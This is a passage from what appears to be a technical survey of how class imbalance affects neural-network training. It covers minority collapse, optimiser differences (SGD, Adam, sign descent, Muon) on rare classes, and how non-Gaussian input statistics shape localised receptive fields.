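If $C=1$, the minority's loss falls unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Early in training, $C$ is roughly the imbalance ratio. At $C=60$, the minority's loss falls only if the angle is below about 91 degrees. At larger angles, it rises until the majority's gradient has shrunk enough. Francazi and colleagues expect the time this takes to grow in proportion to the imbalance.

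Dividing each class's gradient by its length before adding the two makes $C$ equal to 1. With this change, the drop disappeared, and after about 200 epochs the network did better than ordinary gradient descent did at any time in 3,500 epochs. The test set was balanced, so the gain did not come from counting mostly majority examples.

Fixed class weights correct the same problem only while the size of a class predicts the size of its gradient well. Francazi and colleagues found that the imbalance ratio has less influence as training proceeds, and that a class can also have a large gradient because it is hard to learn. This is consistent with the theorem of Shi and colleagues, which requires the weights only at the start of training.

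Mini-batches also make the direction of the minority's gradient noisy, because at 60:1 a batch of 122 examples contains only two from the minority on average. Normalising the gradient's length does not remove that noise. Francazi and colleagues show that the component of a class's normalised gradient in the correct direction is smaller than 1 by an amount inversely proportional to the number of examples from that class in the batch. This shortfall is therefore about 60 times as large for the minority. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent with normalisation still showed the drop, but putting equally many examples of each class into every batch always prevented it.

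The drop also occurs with an adaptive optimiser. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used Adam to train networks with two to six hidden layers on 30 two-class datasets. Training accuracy on the majority class reached 99% within three epochs. On most datasets, training accuracy on the minority class fell to zero, then recovered and eventually reached nearly 100%. Test accuracy generally stayed much lower on the minority class than on the majority class.

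The same study shows that the ratio alone does not decide the outcome. In a dataset of network intrusions with a ratio of 110:1, the classes were so well separated that the network learned both at the same rate. In a protein dataset with a ratio of 111:1 and more than 1,290 minority examples, the network learned the minority class more slowly, but its accuracy on that class did not drop at the start. It did drop at the start in a bacterial dataset with a ratio of only 36:1 but just seven minority examples.

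Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks overfit the minority class and learn representations of it that do not generalise. However, they measured the networks' outputs, not their features, and a biased threshold on good features could produce the same test results. The smallest datasets provide little evidence either way, since a fifth of seven examples leaves one or two for testing. Repeating minority examples until the classes were equal improved test accuracy on the minority but mostly reduced it on the majority. Those runs also stopped once ten epochs had passed without improvement, while the original runs lasted at least 250 epochs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rebalancing.

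A network can learn the minority class more slowly even when it has no hidden features. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonized Gradient Descent for Class Imbalanced Data Stream Online Learning*, trained a linear classifier on one example at a time, with imbalance ratios from 1 to 39. At higher ratios, the majority class's gradients dominated from the start and accuracy on the minority class rose more slowly. The classifier's inputs were fixed, so the delay came entirely from fitting the classifier.

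### Minority collapse late in training

Very long training can do damage that more training does not repair. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, study a simplified model of a network that has trained for a long time. The model keeps only the last layer, and treats each example's features and each class's weight vector as free variables of limited length. With balanced classes, every optimal solution puts the same angle between every pair of class vectors, about 96 degrees for ten classes.

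When classes are strongly imbalanced, the vectors of the rare classes merge, and the network can no longer distinguish those classes from one another. Fang and colleagues, who call this minority collapse, first derived it from the model and then confirmed it in experiments.

A rough calculation shows why merging can be optimal. Suppose that two rare classes each make up a share $q$ of the examples. Move their weight vectors apart by a small amount $\delta$ in opposite directions, and their features by $\epsilon$ in the same way. The scores that distinguish the two classes change in proportion to $\delta\epsilon$, so the average loss falls by about $cq\,\delta\epsilon$ for some constant $c$. The additional length costs $\lambda(\delta^2+\epsilon^2)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and features. Since $\delta^2+\epsilon^2\geq2\delta\epsilon$, separation pays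 only if

$$cq>2\lambda.$$

Below that frequency, the best choice is $\delta=\epsilon=0$. The features merge along with the weight vectors, so retraining the last layer would not separate the classes. Oversampling raises the effective $q$ and can bring a class back above the threshold. A weaker penalty lowers the threshold, and with no penalty the calculation predicts no collapse at any frequency.

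This kind of collapse needs at least two rare classes, so it could not have occurred in the two-class experiments above. In the model, the features can take any values, so the inputs affect the result only through the class frequencies. In a real network, two rare classes that look very different may remain distinguishable in earlier layers even if the last layer merges them.

### Whether imbalance harms the features or the classifier

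In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), Kang and colleagues trained the features and the final classifier separately, and compared several ways of sampling the training images for each. The best features came from ordinary sampling, where every image is equally likely to be drawn, so common classes dominate. They improved accuracy on unbalanced data by retraining only the classifier with classes sampled equally, or by rescaling its weight vectors.

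Other work on image classification supports the approach. *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations* (2023) describes the retraining step as an effective way to raise accuracy on rare classes without changing the features. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) reports that random sampling is, surprisingly, the best choice for learning features in two-stage training. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) states that balancing the classes while the whole network trains makes the features worse, but it also cites a finding that two-stage training can leave a mismatch between the features and the classifier.

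Rescaling the weight vectors improved accuracy without using new images or changing the features, so the improvement must have come from information that the features already contained. The classifier therefore caused at least part of the poor accuracy on rare classes. The improvement also means that these networks had not undergone complete minority collapse, in which the rare classes fully merge.

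But these experiments compare ways of sampling the same unbalanced collection. Rebalancing did not produce better features, but the imbalance may still have harmed them. Oversampling only repeats the few images of a rare class, so the 25-fold shortage of information in the first-step calculation for 99:1 remains. Measuring the harm would require training on balanced and unbalanced collections of the same total size, then fitting a classifier to each set of features using separate, balanced data.

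The contrastive experiments of Liao and colleagues come closer to such a comparison, because the features were learned without labels. Their linear probe was much less accurate on the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 than on the balanced one. This suggests that the features were worse, although fewer images in total or a biased threshold in the probe could account for some of the drop.

The claim that imbalance mainly harms the classifier is therefore most convincing when rare classes have enough examples or share their features with common ones. In the simulations of Shi and colleagues, rare and common classes shared all their features, and the learned features were nearly perfect. When rare classes have few examples and distinctive features, successfully retraining the classifier does not show that the learned features are as good as those balanced data would have produced.

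## Rare classes and the choice of optimiser

Reweighting and resampling change what a network trains on. The optimiser matters too, because the same imbalance delays some optimisers much more than others.

### Learning times in a softmax model

A linear softmax model gives an input $x$ a score for each of $c$ classes, $s=Wx$, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j=e^{s_j}/\sum_i e^{s_i}$. Its loss on an example of class $k$ is $-\log p_k$. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) analyses this model in the simplest unbalanced case. All examples of a class are the same unit vector, and the vectors of different classes are perpendicular. Class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and training starts from $W=0$.

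Let $u$ be the lead of the correct class's score over each of the other scores, which stay equal to one another by symmetry. Gradient descent with very small steps increases the lead at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{c\,\pi_k}{e^u+c-1},$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The time needed to reach a lead of $u$ is therefore

$$t=\frac{1}{\pi_k}\cdot\frac{e^u-1+(c-1)u}{c}.$$

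The learning time depends on class frequency only through the factor $1/\pi_k$, so a class with 0.1% of the data takes exactly 500 times as long to reach any given level of confidence as a class with 50%. With 1,000 classes, the common class reaches a probability of 90% at $t\approx36$ and the rare one at $t\approx18{,}000$.

Sign descent replaces every entry of the gradient with its sign, $+1$ or $-1$. The correct score rises and the others fall, all at speed 1, so $u=2t$ for every class, and all classes reach 90% at $t\approx4.6$. These times can be compared between classes but not between optimisers, because optimisers need different learning rates. Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss falls as $1/(\pi_kt)$ under gradient descent and exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that does not depend on $\pi_k$. They give this rate as $e^{-ct}$, but the equations in their proof lead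 to $e^{-2t}$, which does not change the comparison between classes.

Sign descent is an idealised form of Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. A weight whose gradients are always small therefore moves about as fast as one whose gradients are always large.

A higher learning rate would solve this toy problem, since one large gradient step fits every class. In most problems, though, the frequent classes limit the learning rate. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $\tfrac12\sum_k\pi_kw_k^2$, for which each gradient step multiplies $w_k$ by $1-\eta\pi_k$. If the most common class has half of the data, training diverges when $\eta$ exceeds 4. At $\eta=2$, that class converges in one step, while a class with 0.1% of the data needs about 1,150 steps to get 90% of the way to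 the minimum. Starting from $w_k=1$, sign descent with steps of 0.01 gets both classes that far in 90 steps, but it then oscillates around the minimum unless the steps shrink.

### Changing only the class frequencies

Slow progress on rare classes raises the average loss most when the imbalance is heavy-tailed, as it is for words. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the $k$-th most common word is proportional to $1/k$. If the 50,608 tokens in one of Kunstner and colleagues' vocabularies followed this law exactly, about a third of the text would consist of tokens at least 1,000 times rarer than the most common one.

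Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a language model, on Wikipedia articles. They grouped the tokens by frequency, with each group covering about 10% of the text. SGD lowered the loss on the common tokens but made little or no progress on the rarest, while Adam made progress on every group. The loss on held-out text showed the same pattern.

Text differs from images in many ways besides its class frequencies, so the researchers created the same imbalance in image data. They combined about 50,000 handwritten digits in ten classes with 51,200 copies that carried a small barcode in one corner. Each combination of digit and barcode counted as a separate class, which added 10,240 classes of five images each. On this mixture, gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half, but Adam learned both halves. Gradient descent could learn the barcoded classes on their own. When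 the same convolutional network trained only on those images, both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps.

A ResNet-18 gave a similar result on about 10,000 ImageNet photographs. SGD and Adam performed similarly with ten images per class, but SGD fell behind on the rare classes when the class sizes followed Zipf's law. The same happened with a vision transformer. Even a linear model showed the gap on random inputs that had no relation to their labels.

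The researchers also tested which part of Adam helps with rare classes. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped only a little, whereas sign descent behaved much like Adam. Changing the direction of the update therefore matters most. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved SGD, as one would expect if imbalance causes the delay.

Class imbalance delays gradient descent only if the inputs have something in common. Kunstner and colleagues compared random inputs with mean 1, which all share a common component, with random inputs with mean 0, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. Gradient descent was slow on rare classes only with the mean-1 inputs. The network learns a frequent class quickly because its many examples push the weights in the same direction. If all the examples are perpendicular, the network has to learn each one separately, however many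 others have the same label. Rare classes therefore fall behind when the examples of a class share a pattern, which is the case that matters for feature learning.

### How much of the data is in the tail

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a linear model that predicts each word from the previous one. The $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, and the paper varies $\alpha$. If $\alpha\leq1$, which includes Zipf's law, the number of training steps has to grow with the vocabulary. With a large vocabulary, sign descent with a well-chosen step size works better than gradient descent if $\alpha\leq1$ and worse if $\alpha>1$.

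The quadratic loss above shows why $\alpha=1$ is the dividing line for gradient descent. Suppose every $w_k$ starts at 1 and $\eta=1/\pi_1$. With Zipf frequencies ($\alpha=1$), halving the loss takes about 21 steps for 10,000 words and 210 steps for a million, because a larger vocabulary puts more of the data in the tail. With $\alpha=2$, the most common word makes up about 61% of the text, so one step more than halves the loss for any vocabulary size, and learning rare words as fast as common ones helps little.

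### Other explanations of Adam's advantage

Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only reason Adam outperforms SGD. Adam also outperforms SGD when every step uses the full training set, which removes the sampling noise. This is evidence against an earlier explanation that gradients in language training are unusually noisy and that Adam tolerates this noise better.

Another explanation concerns curvature, which limits how large a step each weight can safely take. Researchers had observed that weights with small gradients often have low curvature too, so Adam takes larger steps where they are safe. In the softmax model, class imbalance produces this relationship during training. Once the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct class, the gradient for the weights of class $k$ is roughly proportional to $(1-p)\pi_k$ and their curvature to $p(1-p)\pi_k$. Both are smaller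 for rarer classes, so the two explanations are compatible.

Architecture may also contribute to Adam's advantage over SGD, independently of class imbalance. Kunstner and colleagues cite a simplified transformer that shows many of the same training difficulties on a regression task, which has no classes. Great depth and vanishing gradients could also favour Adam. Rare words are also rare as inputs, which may slow the learning of their embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside the network). But the vision experiments limit how much architecture can explain. SGD trained a vision transformer about as well as Adam did when the classes were balanced. When they were unbalanced, SGD fell behind Adam even on networks without attention layers.

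### Muon and spectral descent

Adam rescales each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. One can write any gradient matrix as

$$G=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions, the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the gradient pushes along each pair. Spectral descent sets every nonzero $\sigma_i$ to 1, so all the pairs receive updates of equal size. Muon applies this to a running average of the gradients and approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications.

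An example with a $2\times2$ matrix shows how this differs from sign descent. Suppose that the matrix has to store a common fact, whose gradient has size 0.5, and a rare one, whose gradient has size 0.001. If each fact uses its own coordinate, sign descent and spectral descent both learn the two facts at the same speed. If the facts instead use the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the gradient is

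$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.2505&0.2495\\0.2495&0.2505\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four entries are positive, so sign descent changes them all equally. This update contains only the common fact, so sign descent doesn't start learning the rare fact until the common fact's gradient has shrunk below 0.001. Spectral descent replaces $G$ with the identity matrix and still learns both facts equally fast.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, for a linear memory that stores facts as a sum of such input–output pairs. Muon learns frequent and rare facts about equally well whatever directions represent them, whereas with Adam, some choices of directions lead to large differences in error between facts.

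They also trained a language model with 160 million parameters and varied which layers used Muon. With Adam throughout, the validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92. Using Muon on all the attention and feed-forward layers lowered it to 3.57. Most of this gain remained, with a loss of 3.59, when they used Muon only on the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that determine what information is passed on. Earlier research had identified these parts as where transformers store facts. Using Muon only on the attention matrices that determine which words attend to which gave 3.89. In a separate task with many rare facts, models trained with either optimiser learned the frequent facts well, but those trained with Muon learned the rare ones better.

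All these runs used Adam for the embeddings and the output layer, so Muon's advantage came from the layers inside the network. This makes the result more relevant to feature learning than if the advantage had come from treating the output classes more equally in the last layer, where the softmax analysis applies.

### Weak but useful directions

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, compare gradient descent with spectral descent on noisy classes. In their model, the class means are perpendicular and every coordinate has noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the means have length 1, a linear model trained with squared loss on unlimited data has the following weight along the mean of class $k$:

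$$w_k^*\big(1-e^{-(\pi_k+\sigma^2)t}\big)\ \text{ with gradient descent},\qquad \min(t,\,w_k^*)\ \text{ with spectral descent},$$

where $w_k^*=\pi_k/(\pi_k+\sigma^2)$. Both methods end at the same solution, so the optimiser affects only the speed.

With noise $\sigma^2=0.125$, gradient descent learns a class that makes up 50% of the data only about five times as fast as one that makes up 0.1%. Without noise the ratio is 500, but noise reduces it by adding the same amount to both rates. Noise also shrinks the rare class's final weight to 0.008, compared with 0.8 for the common class, whichever optimiser is used. In a two-layer linear network, which must also learn its hidden weights, the time gradient descent takes to learn a class is again proportional to $1/\pi_k$ apart from logarithmic factors, so the ratio returns to at least 500.

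The paper proves that spectral descent has a lower loss on the rarest class until it has fitted that class. The advantage is at least $t/4$, which can be small. With the same noise and three classes, the rarest making up 1% of the data, the theorem applies until $t=0.074$. The guaranteed advantage is then about 0.02, compared with a starting loss of 0.5.

The same idea applies when classes are balanced but the data contain a misleading feature, such as the grass that cows usually stand on. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, using images whose background colour matched the answer 99% of the time. Colour accounted for most of the variation between images, and the digit's shape appeared in directions with less variation. Early in training, networks trained with Muon got better at classifying images whose colour did not match the answer.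 Networks trained with versions of gradient descent and sign descent with momentum took much longer to improve on these images.

Muon also had an early advantage under ordinary class imbalance. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which half of the classes had 20 times as many images as the others, it reached about 20% accuracy on the rare classes after one epoch, while both of those methods reached less than 10%. In small language models trained on children's stories, it learned both rare and frequent tokens faster than SGD or Adam.

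Adam did as well as Muon, or better, in other tests. When the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "not" were a misleading clue, Adam was more accurate than Muon on the group of examples where accuracy was lowest. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs, and gender was the misleading clue, the two were about equal after longer training. Muon beat SGD on both tasks. Equal updates in all directions therefore improve on plain gradient descent, but they are not reliably better than Adam's rescaling of each weight's update.

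Vasudeva and colleagues used large batches because other studies from 2025 had found that the gap between SGD and adaptive optimisers grows with batch size. Class frequencies don't depend on batch size, so imbalance alone cannot determine the size of the gap. The gap may be smaller with small batches because they allow more steps on the same amount of data, which gives SGD more time to learn slow classes.

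### Minorities without labels

In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) consider minorities that the user cannot identify, such as photographs from an unusual scanner. They split the loss into a majority part $L_1$ and an unknown minority part $L_0$. The only assumption about the minority is a limit on its gradient:

$$\|\nabla L_0(\theta)\|\leq\psi\,(\|\theta\|+D),$$

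where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $D$ is a constant. A small $\psi$ means that the minority is small or has little influence on the loss.

Under gradient descent, the majority's loss changes at the rate

$$-\nabla L\cdot(\nabla L-\nabla L_0)=-\|\nabla L\|^2+\nabla L\cdot\nabla L_0.$$

The majority's loss can rise only if the minority's gradient is longer than the total gradient. Training therefore cannot raise the majority's loss while the total gradient is longer than $\psi(\|\theta\|+D)$, whichever permitted minority is present. Lezane and colleagues define the minority-aware zone as the set of weights at which training would raise the majority's loss for at least one permitted minority. The entry time is when training first reaches this zone.

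Outside the zone, gradient descent lowers the loss at a rate of at least $\psi^2D^2$. The loss can fall only by a limited amount, so the entry time is at most of order $1/\psi^2$. The bound is of order $1/\psi$ for sign descent and spectral descent, and of order $\log(1/\psi)$ for Newton's method, which uses the full curvature but is impractical for large networks. If $\psi$ becomes 100 times smaller, the bound grows 10,000-fold for gradient descent and 100-fold for sign descent.

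These are upper bounds. Lezane and colleagues construct losses on which gradient descent and sign descent come close to them, but note that comparing the bounds does not prove that sign descent enters its zone first on a given problem. Entering the zone also does not mean that the network has started to learn the true minority, because the definition requires only some permitted minority. The times also depend on the learning rates. Published rates differ by a factor of about 20 for image classifiers but about 700 for language models, which could outweigh a considerable theoretical advantage.

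In linear regression, one can calculate the entry times exactly. The bounds suggest that the ratio of gradient descent's entry time to sign descent's should grow as $1/\psi$. The ratio grew as $\psi^{-0.90}$ on data about superconductors, close to this prediction, but only as $\psi^{-0.37}$ on data about the release years of songs. Making the minority ten times weaker thus multiplied the ratio by about 8 on the superconductor data and 2.3 on the song data.

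For neural networks, the researchers measured accuracy during training instead. In the forest data, the network had to separate lodgepole pines from all other trees, and the two classes were about equal in size. Aspens were a hidden minority of 1.6%. In CIFAR-10, the researchers removed most of the cars. AdamW, listed in the table, is a common variant of Adam.

| Data and group | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
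|---|---|---|---|
| Forest: aspens | 51.4% | 63.9% | not tested |
| Forest: other trees | 88.3% | 91.0% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10: cars | 86.0% | 91.8% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10: other classes | 92.9% | 95.5% | 98.4% |

AdamW's advantage over SGD was 12.5 points for aspens but less than 3 points for the other trees. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the first 30 iterations. After 40 iterations, accuracy on both groups had reached 99%, so this experiment shows only a difference in speed.

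Lezane and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model for 2,000 steps and tracked the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens. This loss rose at first and then fell with AdamW and Muon, but rose throughout with SGD. The learning rate for SGD was 0.02, while the paper lists about 0.1 for SGD on a model of similar size, so a poorly chosen learning rate may explain part of the difference.

### Learned later or not learned in practice

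Gradient descent learns rare classes if training lasts long enough. Kunstner and colleagues continued training their linear model for 10,000 steps, and the loss eventually fell for every class. For the rarest classes, it dropped below its starting value only after 1,000 steps.

On larger problems, the delay can exceed any realistic training time. In Kunstner and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, SGD's average loss on the rarest 10% of the data was still above its starting value after 15,000 steps. If learning time is proportional to $1/\pi_k$ and the most common word takes 100 steps, the 10,000th most common word takes a million. This estimate extrapolates from the toy model, but it shows how a slow optimiser can fail to learn rare words before training ends.

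Rare classes can lag even when the features are fixed, as Zhou and colleagues showed with a linear classifier. Kunstner and colleagues found the same for rare tokens when they froze the lower layers of a small transformer at their random starting values and trained only the last layer with gradient descent.

Vasudeva and colleagues provide more direct evidence about features. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it in 95% of the training images. After training a ResNet-34, they froze its hidden layers and retrained only the last layer on data in which the digit did not predict the label. Accuracy on the worst group was much lower for the network trained with SGD than for those trained with Adam, Muon or Shampoo (another optimiser that treats weights as matrices). The SGD network's hidden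 layers must therefore have contained less usable information about the vehicles. Muon learned these features sooner than Adam, but Adam eventually reached a similar accuracy. It remains unclear whether SGD would also have caught up with much longer training.

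## Statistics beyond the covariance

Means and covariances do not determine a distribution. A pixel that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does a standard Gaussian pixel. But the average of $x^4$ is 1 for the first pixel and 3 for the second. The usual measure of this difference for a variable with mean 0 is the excess kurtosis,

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]^2}-3.$$

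Excess kurtosis is zero for every Gaussian variable and positive for variables with heavy tails. A pixel that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has an excess kurtosis of $-2$, the lowest possible value. For groups of three or more pixels, higher-order cumulants measure the dependence that means and covariances leave out, and they are all zero for Gaussian inputs.

Edges depend on these higher-order statistics. For example, an image could be a ring of 100 pixels, with one half set to $+1$, the other half set to $-1$, and the pattern rotated to a random position. Two neighbouring pixels are equal 98% of the time and otherwise differ by 2, so their mean squared difference is 0.08. Gaussian images with the same means and covariances have the same mean squared difference, but their neighbouring pixels typically differ by about 0.28 all around the ring. The covariance determines the mean squared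 difference, but not whether the changes are spread around the ring or concentrated in two sharp jumps. The excess kurtosis of the difference between neighbours is 47 in the images with edges and 0 in the Gaussian ones.

An image is also a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) explain in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* that if the statistics are the same at every position in the image, the amplitudes determine the covariance, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. An edge appears where many waves line up, which depends on their phases. When the researchers combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, the result looked like a noisy picture of the bird.

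### Localised receptive fields

The receptive field of a hidden neuron is its weight vector, arranged as an image. In the first layer of trained image classifiers, receptive fields often cover only a small region of the image. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) investigates which property of the inputs produces this localisation in a fully connected network, where every neuron receives every pixel.

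They first drew Gaussian images $z$ in which the correlation between two pixels at distance $r$ is $e^{-(r/\xi)^2}$, then transformed each pixel:

$$x_i=\frac{\mathrm{erf}(g z_i/\sqrt2)}{Z(g)}.$$

The constant $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. When the gain $g$ is small, the transformation is almost linear and the images stay nearly Gaussian. A large gain pushes most pixels towards one of two values, with sharp edges between regions. The network had to distinguish images with a correlation length $\xi$ of a tenth of the image's width from images with twice that correlation length. For comparison, the researchers drew Gaussian images for each class with the same covariance as that class's transformed images. The two classes have different covariances in both the transformed and the Gaussian datasets, so a network can solve the task without higher-order statistics.

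They measured localisation with the inverse participation ratio (IPR),

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}.$$

The IPR is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and $1/D$ if all $D$ weights are equal. For images of $28\times28$ pixels, it is about 0.0013 if all weights are equal and 0.1 if ten weights are equal and the rest are zero.

A network with 100 hidden neurons classified more than 98% of the transformed images correctly. About half of its neurons developed localised receptive fields, and the others learned combinations of waves that extended across the whole image. On the Gaussian images, no neuron became localised, but accuracy was only slightly lower, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed how different the features were. With enough neurons, the localised fields covered the whole image and resembled the local filters built into a convolutional network.

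A simplified model with one neuron explains the difference. With Gaussian inputs, the average update depends on the inputs only through their covariance. The covariance is the same at every position, so its eigenvectors are waves, and the neuron's weights become a combination of a few of them. Non-Gaussian inputs add a term that combines the fourth-order cumulants with products of three weights. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed this term from the equations, the neuron did not become localised at any gain.

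### Which non-Gaussian inputs produce localisation

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derive an equation for a single ReLU neuron on a similar task, with target 1 for the longer correlation length and 0 for the shorter one. Early in training, the weights approximately follow

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt}=\varphi(a)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w,$$

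where $\tau$ sets the time scale, $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances of the two classes, and $a_i$ is the correlation between pixel $i$ and the neuron's input $w\cdot x$ in class 1. The second term mainly limits the size of the weights. The function $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately and depends on the distribution of a single pixel. For pixels with variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, its expansion begins

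$$\varphi(a)\approx\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\left(a-\frac{\kappa}{6}\,a^3\right).$$

If $\kappa$ is negative, pixels that already correlate strongly with the neuron get a disproportionately large update. For $\pm1$ pixels, the exact formula gives a $\varphi$ about 5.1 times as large at a correlation of 0.8 as at 0.2, compared with 4 times for Gaussian pixels. The region with the largest weights therefore outgrows the rest. Positive $\kappa$ has the opposite effect. Lufkin and colleagues conclude that sufficiently negative excess kurtosis leads to localisation and sufficiently positive excess kurtosis prevents it.

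The derivation assumes that distant pixels are nearly independent and that no single weight dominates, so it breaks down once the neuron becomes localised. It still predicted the simulation results well. Across 30 random starts, the IPR was close to 1 for clearly negative kurtosis and close to 0 for positive kurtosis. In 26 of 28 runs on $\pm1$ inputs, the equation correctly predicted which pixel would have the largest weight.

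Non-Gaussian inputs alone do not prevent the neuron from learning a wave. Lufkin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the neuron learns a wave if the inputs have an elliptical distribution, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. In their simulations, one such distribution gave the neuron's input infinite kurtosis, yet the learned weights differed from a perfect sine wave by only about 10%.

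The results for larger networks mostly agree with those for one neuron. With fixed output weights, ten neurons became localised when the pixels had an excess kurtosis of $-0.93$, but not when it was 3.28. With trained output weights, some neurons learned slow waves even though the kurtosis was negative. Image classifiers learn filters with a preferred orientation, but none of these networks did, so the model explains only part of what happens with photographs.

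### The cost of finding a non-Gaussian direction

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds localised filters without labels. It first whitens the inputs to make them isotropic, then looks for a direction $w$ in which the projection $w\cdot x$ is as far from Gaussian as possible. A contrast function $G$, such as the excess kurtosis, measures this distance. ICA works whether the excess kurtosis is positive or negative. Lufkin and colleagues tested ICA on inputs with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, and it found localised filters, although their theory predicts that a neural network would not find them on the same inputs.

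Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, use ICA as a simple model of feature learning. On patches of photographs, ICA finds oriented edge filters much like those in the first layer of convolutional networks, while the directions of largest variance look like waves that cover the whole patch. The researchers also tracked three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of the first layer's outputs rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the same period in which edge filters appeared in AlexNet, one of the three networks.

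Lufkin and colleagues' result is about the kurtosis of single pixels, so it is compatible with the heavy-tailed outputs of the edge filters. In the ring example, each pixel has an excess kurtosis of $-2$, but a filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels has an output with an excess kurtosis of 47.

To measure how many examples ICA needs, Ricci and colleagues hide one non-Gaussian direction $v$ in $d$-dimensional noise:

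$$x=S\big(\sqrt\beta\,\nu v+z\big),\qquad \nu=\pm1.$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the signal, and the matrix $S$ whitens the inputs. The covariance therefore contains no information about $v$, and the lowest-order cumulant that does is the fourth. The table gives the number of examples needed to find $v$, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Examples needed | For $d=100$ |
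|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | $d$ | 100 |
| SGD on a smoothed loss, with kurtosis as contrast function | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| Plain online SGD | $d^3$ | 1 million |
| FastICA, one step from a random start | $d^4$ | 100 million |

No efficient algorithm is expected to need fewer than about $d^2$ examples. FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, computes each step from a whole batch of examples:

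$$w\;\leftarrow\;\mathbb{E}\big[x\,G'(w\cdot x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[G''(w\cdot x)\big]\,w,$$

and then rescales $w$ to length 1. With unlimited data, one such step finds $v$ almost exactly. A rough calculation shows why a finite batch has to be so large. A random start has an overlap with $v$ of about $d^{-1/2}$, so the useful part of the step is of order $d^{-3/2}$, because the fourth-order signal grows with the cube of the overlap. Averaging over $n$ examples leaves random noise of length about $\sqrt{d/n}$. After rescaling, the squared overlap is therefore about $n/d^4$. This exceeds the starting value of $1/d$ only when $n$ is above $d^3$, and approaches 1 only when $n$ is close to $d^4$. The theorem gives the same rates.

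Online SGD needs $d^3$ examples because the loss has an information exponent of 4. Smoothing averages the loss over weight vectors some distance from the current one, where the signal is easier to detect. With the largest smoothing distance the theorem allows, the number of examples falls to about $d^2$, but only if the contrast function also has an information exponent of 4. Excess kurtosis meets this condition, but the two most widely used contrast functions have an exponent of 2, and smoothing does not help them. The best contrast function therefore depends on the data, which the user does not know in advance.

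On random patches of ImageNet photographs, FastICA made no progress with $2d$ examples but improved from the start with $2d^2$, far fewer than the theory requires. Ricci and colleagues ruled out third-order cumulants as the explanation because FastICA's contrast functions are symmetric and therefore insensitive to them. Heavy-tailed hidden variables did not explain the result either, since simulations with them still followed the theory. Photographs seem to contain directions that are more strongly non-Gaussian than those in the model, although the researchers' estimates of this strength changed considerably with patch size. The experiment also compared only two sample sizes, which is too few to show how the number of examples needed grows with $d$.

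### Means first, then covariances

Some statistics are harder to learn than others, which suggests that networks learn the easier ones first. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) proposes that networks first use the class means, then the covariances, and only later higher-order statistics. The paper calls this a distributional simplicity bias.

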